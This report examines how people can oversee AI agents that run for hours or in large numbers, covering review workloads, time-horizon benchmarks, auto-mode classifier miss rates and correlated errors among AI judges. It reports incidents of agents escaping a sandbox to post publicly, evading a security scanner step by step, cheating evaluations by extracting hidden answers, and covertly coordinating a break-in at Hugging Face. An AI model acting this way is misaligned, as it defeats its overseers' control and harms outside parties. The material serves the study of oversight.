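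Running costs would do little to deter such an attacker. AISI estimates that a long attempt costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. If open-weight models become able to complete these attacks on their own, attackers will have less to do themselves and will still face no review by the developer. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jump in closed models' abilities.

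Someone who misuses a model that nobody monitors may still need something from other people. A person planning to make a pathogen has to obtain the DNA, and if they order it from a company that screens orders, an employee there may ask what it is for.

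## Oversight of agents that run for hours or in large numbers

An employee who questions a DNA order can take all day over it because the company won't make the DNA until they are satisfied, whereas a coding agent under automated approval keeps working. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic marketing article, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did when it asked for permission by default. The figure covers all use of the product, but the article doesn't give the two durations behind it. The increase doesn't mean that people give Claude Code a ninth of the attention they used to, because many of the old prompts got very little.

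The article gives the example of Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro. He started an agent at 10 p.m., it ran until 5 a.m., and in the morning he had three pull requests to read. In January, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

### What changes as a run gets longer

Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds. In a seven-hour night, it takes 2,520 actions before anyone checks its work. If each action has a one in 1,000 chance of being a serious mistake, the chance of at least one during the night is about 92%. Over 40 actions, it is about 4%.

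The agent also builds on its mistakes. Reid and colleagues note that early errors compound over every later step in work such as long-range planning, where nothing shows whether a step was right. Suppose an agent misreads a column of data in its first half hour and then runs experiments on it all night. The three pull requests in the morning will agree with each other because they share the same error, and their agreement may wrongly reassure the reviewer. Software gives some protection, since a failed test can expose a mistake within seconds.

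Instructions can also lose their effect during a long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, until it trained one specifically to remember them. An agent given a limit at 10 p.m. may therefore be less likely to follow it by 4 a.m.

Few people have time to read the full record of what an agent did. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, which would take about 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute, and some agents' records run to many millions of tokens.

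The reviewer may also have lost track of what each agent is doing. Zhou often has three or four sessions open and checks in on each when he needs to. If he needed 15 to 30 minutes to catch up with each, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, checking four agents would take one to two hours, and the first would have moved on by the time he finished.

The harm may be complete before anyone reviews the agent's work. If an agent emails the wrong file to a customer at 11 p.m., a reviewer who starts at 8 a.m. can only deal with the consequences.

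### A thousand agents at once

A thousand agents that each take one action every ten seconds produce 360,000 actions an hour. If a person needs ten seconds to read each action, reading them all takes 1,000 hours, so keeping up would require 1,000 people reading without a break, one for each agent. At the same pace, keeping up with the 30,000 agents that Anthropic has reported on one of its platforms would require 30,000 readers.

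The number of readers needed at any moment is

R = N × r / t

where N is the number of agents, r is the time a person needs to read one action, and t is the time between one agent's actions. The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula, because people who keep up never build a backlog. If nobody reads until morning, though, a seven-hour night leaves 7,000 hours of reading, or about three and a half years of full-time work for one person.

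Few companies would try to read every action, and most actions wouldn't be worth the effort. If 0.8% are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its own sample, people have to read 2,880 actions each hour before the agents take them, and can leave the rest for later. Ten seconds is very little time to judge an action that nobody can undo. At a minute each, one hour's irreversible actions take 48 hours to read, so the company needs 48 people on duty.

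Limiting the agents' permissions can cut the number further. Suppose the company gives the agents copies of its data instead of the originals and blocks messages to anyone outside, and this removes nine-tenths of the irreversible actions. The remaining 288 take less than five hours to read, so five people can keep up with 1,000 agents. Nuro's engineers similarly block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it, so nobody has to review them.

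This still works only if people catch reversible mistakes in time and the permissions hold. If an agent gets around the permissions, the 359,712 actions an hour that nobody reads may no longer be safe to ignore, so someone also has to watch for attempts to do that.

### What a time horizon measures

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects reading time horizons as evidence of how long an agent can work alone, though people often quote them that way.

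METR pays professionals to do its tasks, most of them in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

The table's dated values for the first three models come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The next three come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file on 6 October 2026. The last comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

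| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | Released December 2025 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added by METR in May 2026 | Roughly 16 hours |

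METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January with a larger set of tasks and found that the horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold each year.

The newest values are the least certain. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Lee explains that METR needs tasks a model can't do to find the upper end of its ability, and the best models now solve some of the hardest ones. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 60 hours.

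METR's most recent measurement, from June 2026, was even harder to interpret. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. As of 6 October, it had logged no update to its main page since May.

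These measurements also depend on human review. A typical evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs, which METR says should take about a day. In practice the process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment fails and partly because several people have to check the runs flagged as possible cheating.

An agent's running time can be shorter or longer than its time horizon. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model may need only a few hours for a task that takes a person 12 hours. An agent could also run for weeks by solving 1,000 one-hour problems in a row, which METR would count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

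People still have to review 12-hour tasks done by a model with a 12-hour horizon, because that horizon is measured at 50% success. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar that doesn't address reliable performance at all. At 80% success, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes. One in five tasks of that length still fails, and reviewers have to identify which ones.

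The test conditions are also easier than those in most workplaces. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of the tasks involve other agents and very few penalize mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with figures that AI companies published about their internal work. He estimates that the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. He finds a gap of more than thirtyfold between the benchmark and the company figures. Some of it arises because METR times people who are new to each task, and an expert in the area might be up to ten times faster, but this can't explain the whole gap.

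### How long people took to notice

OpenAI's account of its long-running model, published on 20 July 2026, includes a case where people noticed a breach quickly but too late to prevent it. During limited internal use, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, then opened a pull request on the contest's public page.

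Anyone who was watching had an hour to step in. OpenAI says it "quickly closed" the pull request but doesn't say how quickly. Other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Closing the pull request couldn't undo what they had learned, so an action that looks reversible in the software may have irreversible effects.

In another run, the model got around a security scanner in steps that each looked acceptable. A person reviewing them one at a time could easily have approved them all. After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and prompt the user to look more closely. OpenAI gave users a better view of what the model had done and resumed limited access.

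OpenAI took much longer to learn of another incident, in which agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. This happened in June 2026, and the company found out in August. After a delay like that, people can investigate and make repairs, but it is usually too late to interrupt the run.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. The test was supposed to run in an isolated environment. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

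| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced unusual activity to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software store, and took it offline |
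| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert pointed OpenAI to other activity by agents inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to recognise that its agents had taken part. The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, rather than the break-in, set off the alert that began the investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool.

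More people reading alerts might not have helped on 27 June, because somebody did read that one. They even found the message board. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board, or understand its importance, in early July. The company had the information, and what it lacked was someone who had all of it and knew that it was a reason to stop. (All three alerts came at a weekend, though OpenAI doesn't say whether staffing played a part.)

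#### Too much to read afterwards

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or nearly 600 an hour. Two people on duty at all times could have kept up by spending ten seconds on each message or file.

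But the readers would first have had to know to look in the software store's cache, where the agents wrote their messages as folder names. The cache eventually held about 20 million entries. An agent needed only permission to install software packages to create a folder there, so a reviewer who saw one such action would have had little reason to object. The messages were also hard to understand without context, so ten seconds per message is an optimistic estimate.

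The investigators could not read the agents' full records. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at a million tokens per transcript, reading them all would have taken one person about 34 years of full-time work. The investigators instead had other AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could check only in part. In one case, the investigators took some time to notice that an agent had left out a large amount of data. METR is therefore less confident in its findings than it would be for an incident small enough for people to read in full.

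Hugging Face had the same problem on a smaller scale. According to The Record, its security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and tried to use leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked part of the work. At a minute per event, seven people would need about a working week to read them all by hand, or 283 hours in total.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI tightened its agents' access to networks and extended automated monitoring to its research runs, aiming to cover every model that can use tools. Its new rules for alerts affect human attention most directly. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

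The new rule reverses what happened in June, when the run continued because nobody saw a clear reason to stop it. A reviewer who is unsure should now pause the run, so a shortage of attention leads to lost computing time instead of unchecked activity. False alarms therefore waste more computing time, which may put pressure on the company to make the monitor less sensitive. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, as a driverless truck pulls off the road when nobody answers its request for help.

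Notifying someone in half an hour and getting a decision half an hour later is fast for people, but the 1,000 agents in the earlier example would take another 360,000 actions in that hour.

Stopping everything takes time too. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models that did most of the hacking, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

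### Fewer checks in better places

Many people who run agents for hours would say they don't need to read more. They would rather set a clear goal, block the worst actions, approve the few that matter and judge the result. When mistakes only waste the agent's work, they are often right that reading more would take more effort than it saves.

Suppose a check takes c hours of a person's time, the agent makes m serious mistakes an hour, and each check finds any mistake and sends the agent back to the point before it. With a check every T hours, a mistake spoils T/2 hours of work on average. If v is the value of an hour of the agent's work compared with an hour of the person's, the total cost per hour is

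c/T + v × m × T/2

and it is lowest when

T = √(2c / (v × m))

If a check takes 12 minutes (c = 0.2) and the agent makes one mistake every ten hours (m = 0.1), the best interval between checks is two hours when the agent's time is worth as much as the person's. When it is worth a tenth as much, the interval rises to more than six hours, close to the length of Zhou's overnight run. Waiting until morning is therefore sensible for someone who loses little by discarding a night's work. Better models justify longer intervals, but not in proportion to the drop in mistakes. An agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes still needs checking half as often.

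The formula assumes that checks find every mistake, but people in the coding experiments missed many. It also doesn't apply if a mistake harms something outside the work, because the damage is then more than a few wasted hours.

The companies in Vorwerck's article seem to follow roughly this logic, giving most of the work little attention and saving close review for places where a mistake would be hard to undo. Zhou's team gives its overnight agents tasks with a clear numerical score, so a bad result shows up in the score. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, Zhou goes back to approving each step. At Gusto, a business software company, Chad Kunsman checks every action by hand when an agent works on live systems. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

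This shows that such an arrangement can work, but not that it is safe. Anthropic chose the customers, and none of them reports how many harmful actions got through. At Gusto, about 10% of session records since mid-May included an action that auto mode had blocked. The company takes this as a sign that the check works, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

OpenAI has somewhat better evidence from its long-running model. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new monitor running. The monitor caught considerably more than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. However, the company gives no numbers, and it tested the monitor on the same kinds of failure that had prompted it to build one. One of the misses was a command to shut down every process the model had permission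 to stop, which did no damage because it timed out.

On 20 July, the day it linked other agents to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also said it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That is consistent with the break-in, because the hacking tests ran without those safeguards. In June, METR had likewise called OpenAI's detection of misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol a reassuring sign, and credited it in part to the company's extensive monitoring of internal use. But that monitoring had focused on coding and much less on research runs, where the break-in began. A few well-placed checks can work well where a company has installed them, but they provide no information about what happens elsewhere.

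Outsiders are in a weaker position because they can't choose where the checks go. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to supervise agents or intervene when necessary. Their argument is legal, with the European Union's AI Act as its main example, but the Hugging Face case supports it. The break-in lasted three days, so a regulator who inspected the company every few months would almost certainly have missed it.

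OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, which is its strongest claim for well-placed checks. This is plausible, but it is the company's own claim about a monitor tuned with hindsight. An earlier page also might not have been enough. Staff had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the run continue, so the outcome would have depended as much on the new rule about pausing as on the monitor.

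## Automated review in place of human review

OpenAI's monitor is one of many models that now do part of a reviewer's job. Some automated checks apply exact rules, as Lean does with the steps of a proof, but no exact rule can settle whether a user who asked for a cleanup meant to include the branches on the remote server. Coding companies therefore pass such questions to another model, which can misjudge them. Claude Code's auto mode uses this kind of check. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

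### How the check behind auto mode works

The agent can take many actions without review by a classifier. It can read and search files, which changes nothing, and edit files inside the project folder, where version control lets a developer see and undo the changes. It can also take actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.

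Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve a bad command. The classifier checks each action against the user's request and more than 20 rules, which cover actions such as irreversible deletion and sending internal data elsewhere.

In the fast first stage, the model gives a single yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the first stage blocks the action, the same model reviews the same information in a slower second stage and reasons through the case before deciding.

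When the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running without a user, the session ends.

### What the second stage gains and loses

In March 2026, Anthropic reported how each stage performed on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

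| | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. It can't reduce the misses, because it only examines actions that the first stage has already blocked.

For the developer with 400 prompts a day, four of them dangerous, the first stage alone would block about 34 harmless commands a day. With both stages, that number falls to one or two, but the number of dangerous commands that get through rises from about one every four days to about two every three days.

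False alarms matter more on long runs. Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds and the classifier checks every action. With the first stage alone, false alarms would use up the limit of 20 blocks in about 39 minutes, and the agent would then need a person. With both stages, it could run for nearly 14 hours. Using the stricter first stage alone would therefore have brought back many of the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

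The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully approves every action.

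### How much the miss rate depends on the test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of auto mode and found that it missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions. They wrote 128 requests for routine tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting a service. Many requests left some doubt about which items the user meant, and each test environment put the items the agent was allowed to act on next to similar ones it had to leave alone.

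Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which the agent happened to overstep. Ji and colleagues designed their test around the boundary of what the user had authorised, and 142 of the agent's 253 actions crossed it. They say the 81% and the 17% aren't comparable. Their 81% also includes actions that auto mode allows without a check. Of the actions that reached it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

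The study had no human reviewers for comparison. A user who knew which jobs were theirs would probably have caught more, at least while they were still reading the prompts.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Apollo retested the classifier after the changes, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The table compares the results.

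| Test | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases of overstepping | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic, synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 142 | 81.0% |
| Anthropic, commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, as reported by Anthropic | Not reported | 12% before the changes, 7% after |

A second outside test, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), measured harm instead of misses. It gave an agent 682 coding tasks that could easily lead to harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data. Harm occurred in 19.7% of the tasks without an approval step and in 14.8% under auto mode, so the check seems to have prevented about a quarter of the harm. However, the test used an OpenAI model as the classifier, and the agent ran in a different harness when it had no approval step. The result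 is better evidence about the general design than about the product Anthropic's customers use.

A company that wants to know how many dangerous actions auto mode would miss in its own work has to measure the miss rate on actions like the ones its agents take, because it can't get the answer from any of these tests.

### What a second reviewer adds

A company might hope to catch more by having a person and a classifier review the same action. This table is based on Anthropic's counts for the dangerous commands in its study of 1,053 paid testers.

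| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the classifier missed 11.0%. Both missed the same 110 commands, or 10.4% of the total. If their errors were independent, that overlap would have been about 100 commands, or 9.5%.

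This seemingly small difference reduces how much the testers add. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that it allowed, but they refused only six. Adding a tester after the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Some commands probably look harmless to both people and models. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap if each tester saw a different command, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few, one deceptive command could account for most of the gap.

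Adding the classifier after the testers would have helped far more, since it blocked 800 of the 910 commands they approved. Anthropic's automated code reviewer also adds something to human work. It would have caught about a third of the past bugs it was tested on, and every bug in that third had reached the live website despite the existing checks. But that figure doesn't count false alarms, which engineers would also have had to read.

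A trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference, also suggests that human and AI reviewers catch different problems. Papers received an AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 46.6% of the committee members who responded to a survey thought the AI review had found concerns that a person would have had difficulty catching. Slightly more, 49.4%, thought it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. The survey measured opinions, and nobody planted errors to compare what the human and AI reviews found.

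### When the second reviewer is another model

Two models can review far more work than a model and a person, but they may make the same mistakes. If one reviewer misses a share m₁ of the bad items and the other misses m₂, the share that both miss is

P = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where r is the correlation between their errors. It is zero if the errors are independent, and one if two reviewers with the same miss rate always miss the same items. For the testers and the classifier it was only about 0.09.

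Two models' errors can be strongly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.56.

Suppose two such models are each wrong on 8% of the questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of the questions. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on about 4.8%, and the second model would correct only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, instead of 92%. In the actual test, the models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

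Buying a model from a second supplier doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three of Google's Gemini models did with each other.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues also made ten judges from five smaller models, using two kinds of prompt for each. The average correlation was 0.21, and they estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

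n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

which gives about 3.5 for the ten. Including the smaller models in a group of six leading ones doubled this number, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the smaller models were also wrong more often, and a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. A company that picks the two most accurate models it can find may therefore benefit less from adding the second than it expects.

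Sending doubtful cases to a different type of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a more specialised kind of judge tended to get the same cases wrong, so passing cases between them gained little.

In these studies, models mostly choose or grade an answer. A second reviewer can help more when the task is to find errors in a long document, because each reviewer can overlook different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. For the seven errors that none found, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He didn't measure false alarms, so a person might have to check many harmless passages to find the 93 real errors.

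Unlike the paid testers, models don't get tired. Auto mode blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session had lasted. But an automated reviewer can become less careful for other reasons. In a test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written summaries of company accounts. When told that only 3% of the drafts contained errors, it looked up fewer figures and let more defects through, even with an added instruction to treat such claims as unverified.

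### Helping a person judge

AI can also help people review work that they couldn't judge alone. In a method called debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. A person who can't find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it when the other copy points it out.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a debate between AI models helps people judge which of two statements is true. The statements covered ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time,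 accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

Debate improved people's accuracy, but from a low baseline. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the subject. Even after the debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time. Groups using weighted votes reached 65.3% accuracy.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which AI debate made people 6.9 percentage points more accurate in judging claims about COVID-19, while a single AI adviser made them 1.3 points less accurate.

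Simpler kinds of help have done worse. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always. In one study, some participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. In a second, some received the model's advice on how to check its claims online. Neither gave an overall advantage. In the second study, people became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, after researching them.

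The two sets of results differ partly because they ask different things of the reviewer. The model in the first of Recchia and colleagues' studies, a version of GPT-4, answered 75% of the questions correctly by itself, so participants could get 75% right by always agreeing with it. Help with judging is only useful there if it beats simple trust. In a debate, the two sides disagree, so a person can't just agree with the model. This makes debate a better test of whether people can recognise the truth, but a person who reaches 58% that way may still do worse than one who trusts a good model. (Trust is no help, of course, if the question is whether the model deserves it.)

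Debates also take time to read. At 240 words a minute, a person needs two and a half minutes to read a 600-word debate, so reading one for each of 400 prompts would take nearly 17 hours. If only about three of the 400 prompts concern something irreversible, as Anthropic's 0.8% would suggest, reading the debates about those three would take less than eight minutes.

A weaker model could read the debates in place of a human. When Carro and colleagues tried this, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

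### The work that stays with people

People still have to decide what an automated reviewer should block, handle the cases it gets wrong or can't settle, and test whether it works. These jobs grow at different rates as agents do more.

The work of setting rules grows most slowly. Auto mode comes with default rules, and a company can add its own, list the systems it trusts and make exceptions. One set of rules can cover everyone at a company. Garner Health, for example, used its central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. A company has to revisit the rules when agents start a new kind of work or gain access to a new system, but not when they do ten times as much of the same work.

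The number of disputed cases grows with the number of actions. The thousand agents in the earlier example take 360,000 actions an hour. If all of these went to the classifier and nearly all were harmless, a 0.4% false alarm rate would mean about 1,440 wrongly blocked actions an hour. If the agents found another way to continue in nine cases out of ten and a person spent a minute on each of the rest, the reviews would take 2.4 hours of work every hour, so three people could keep up. Ten thousand agents would need 24 people. This is a tiny fraction of the staff needed to read every action, but a company that keeps adding agents must keep adding people unless the false alarm rate falls.

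The number of test cases needed to measure a miss rate doesn't depend on how many actions the agents take, but people have to repeat the tests whenever the model, the rules or the agents' work changes. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples with trusted answers to estimate how accurate a group of AI judges is and which mistakes the judges share. In one of their experiments, 100 examples labelled by people were enough to choose a voting method for each new setting.

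Higher volume also requires a reviewer with a lower miss rate, and a lower rate takes more test cases to confirm. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions a year and a company can tolerate ten getting through. The reviewer's miss rate then has to be 1% or less. To be 95% confident of that, the company needs about 300 test cases in a row without a miss. If the agents attempt 10,000 and the company still tolerates only ten, the rate has to be 0.1% or less, which takes about 3,000 cases to confirm. The measured miss rate was at least 5% in every test of auto mode described above.

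Dangerous actions from real work are also hard to collect. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a person would have to read about 300,000 to find 300. Anthropic had only 52 because the agent had to attempt each one in a real session, and somebody had to notice and label it. Having a model invent test cases is much cheaper, but if that model shares the reviewer's blind spots, it may never produce the cases that the reviewer would miss.

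Some actions may still go to a person every time. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on. If agents make ten times as many of these changes, users who follow that advice will spend ten times as many hours reviewing them.

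## Pressure to remove human review and proposals to keep it

Users of auto mode can ignore Anthropic's advice about live systems. An organisation that makes its agents wait for human review loses time, while much of the benefit can go to other people.

### Who gains when review goes

Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on reviewing its agents' work, and the review prevents one accident every ten months. Each accident would do $300,000 of damage, $50,000 of it to the company and the rest to its customers. The review therefore prevents $30,000 of damage a month, but only $5,000 of that would have fallen on the company. If the company drops review, it saves a net $5,000 a month and its customers lose $25,000. If the company had to compensate them in full, it would keep the reviewers.

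A careful company might accept the $5,000 cost of doing the job properly, until a rival without reviewers starts delivering in half the time and takes its customers.

Individual users have similar reasons to review less. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users incentives to provide less of it (cited in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Gardhouse and colleagues add that oversight can undermine the main reason for buying an agent, which is that it works by itself.

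Good evidence shows that human review falls as output rises, including the case of the software company that sent much of its growing volume of code to automated reviewers. Evidence that competition is the cause is harder to find. The clearest example concerns the development of models rather than the review of their actions. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

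Other organisations hold back from deploying agents. Reid and colleagues say that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors refuse to approve behaviour that they can't characterise or guarantee. Organisations usually get approval by restricting the agent until it fits an ordinary risk assessment, which also rules out some useful work. These assessors protect their own organisation, so their caution may not extend to harm to others.

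Anthropic also thinks users give models less freedom than the models can handle. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* illustrates this with Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of about five hours when the longest Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes. But it warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, and users may have had few tasks that needed a longer turn.

### What a required human adds

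In February 2026, six months before it changed Claude Code's default, Anthropic argued against rules that make people approve every action. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes the company as saying that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits." Anthropic wanted regulators to ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. Gomes and McPeak make a similar argument about the coding tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, saying that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Anthropic and Cursor's developer both offer an automated alternative to the prompts, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the experiments on approval fatigue give it some support.

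In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can justify adopting a doubtful algorithm because a person has the final say, then blame that person if the algorithm fails.

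Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before going ahead. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the person and keep the algorithm.

A third view is that people should keep authority over consequential actions and organisations should equip them to exercise it. Passi and Singh take roughly this position. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of their work, intervention becomes meaningful only when users have enough knowledge, visibility and control. Reid and colleagues similarly want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and undo its actions, so that they can do more than approve.

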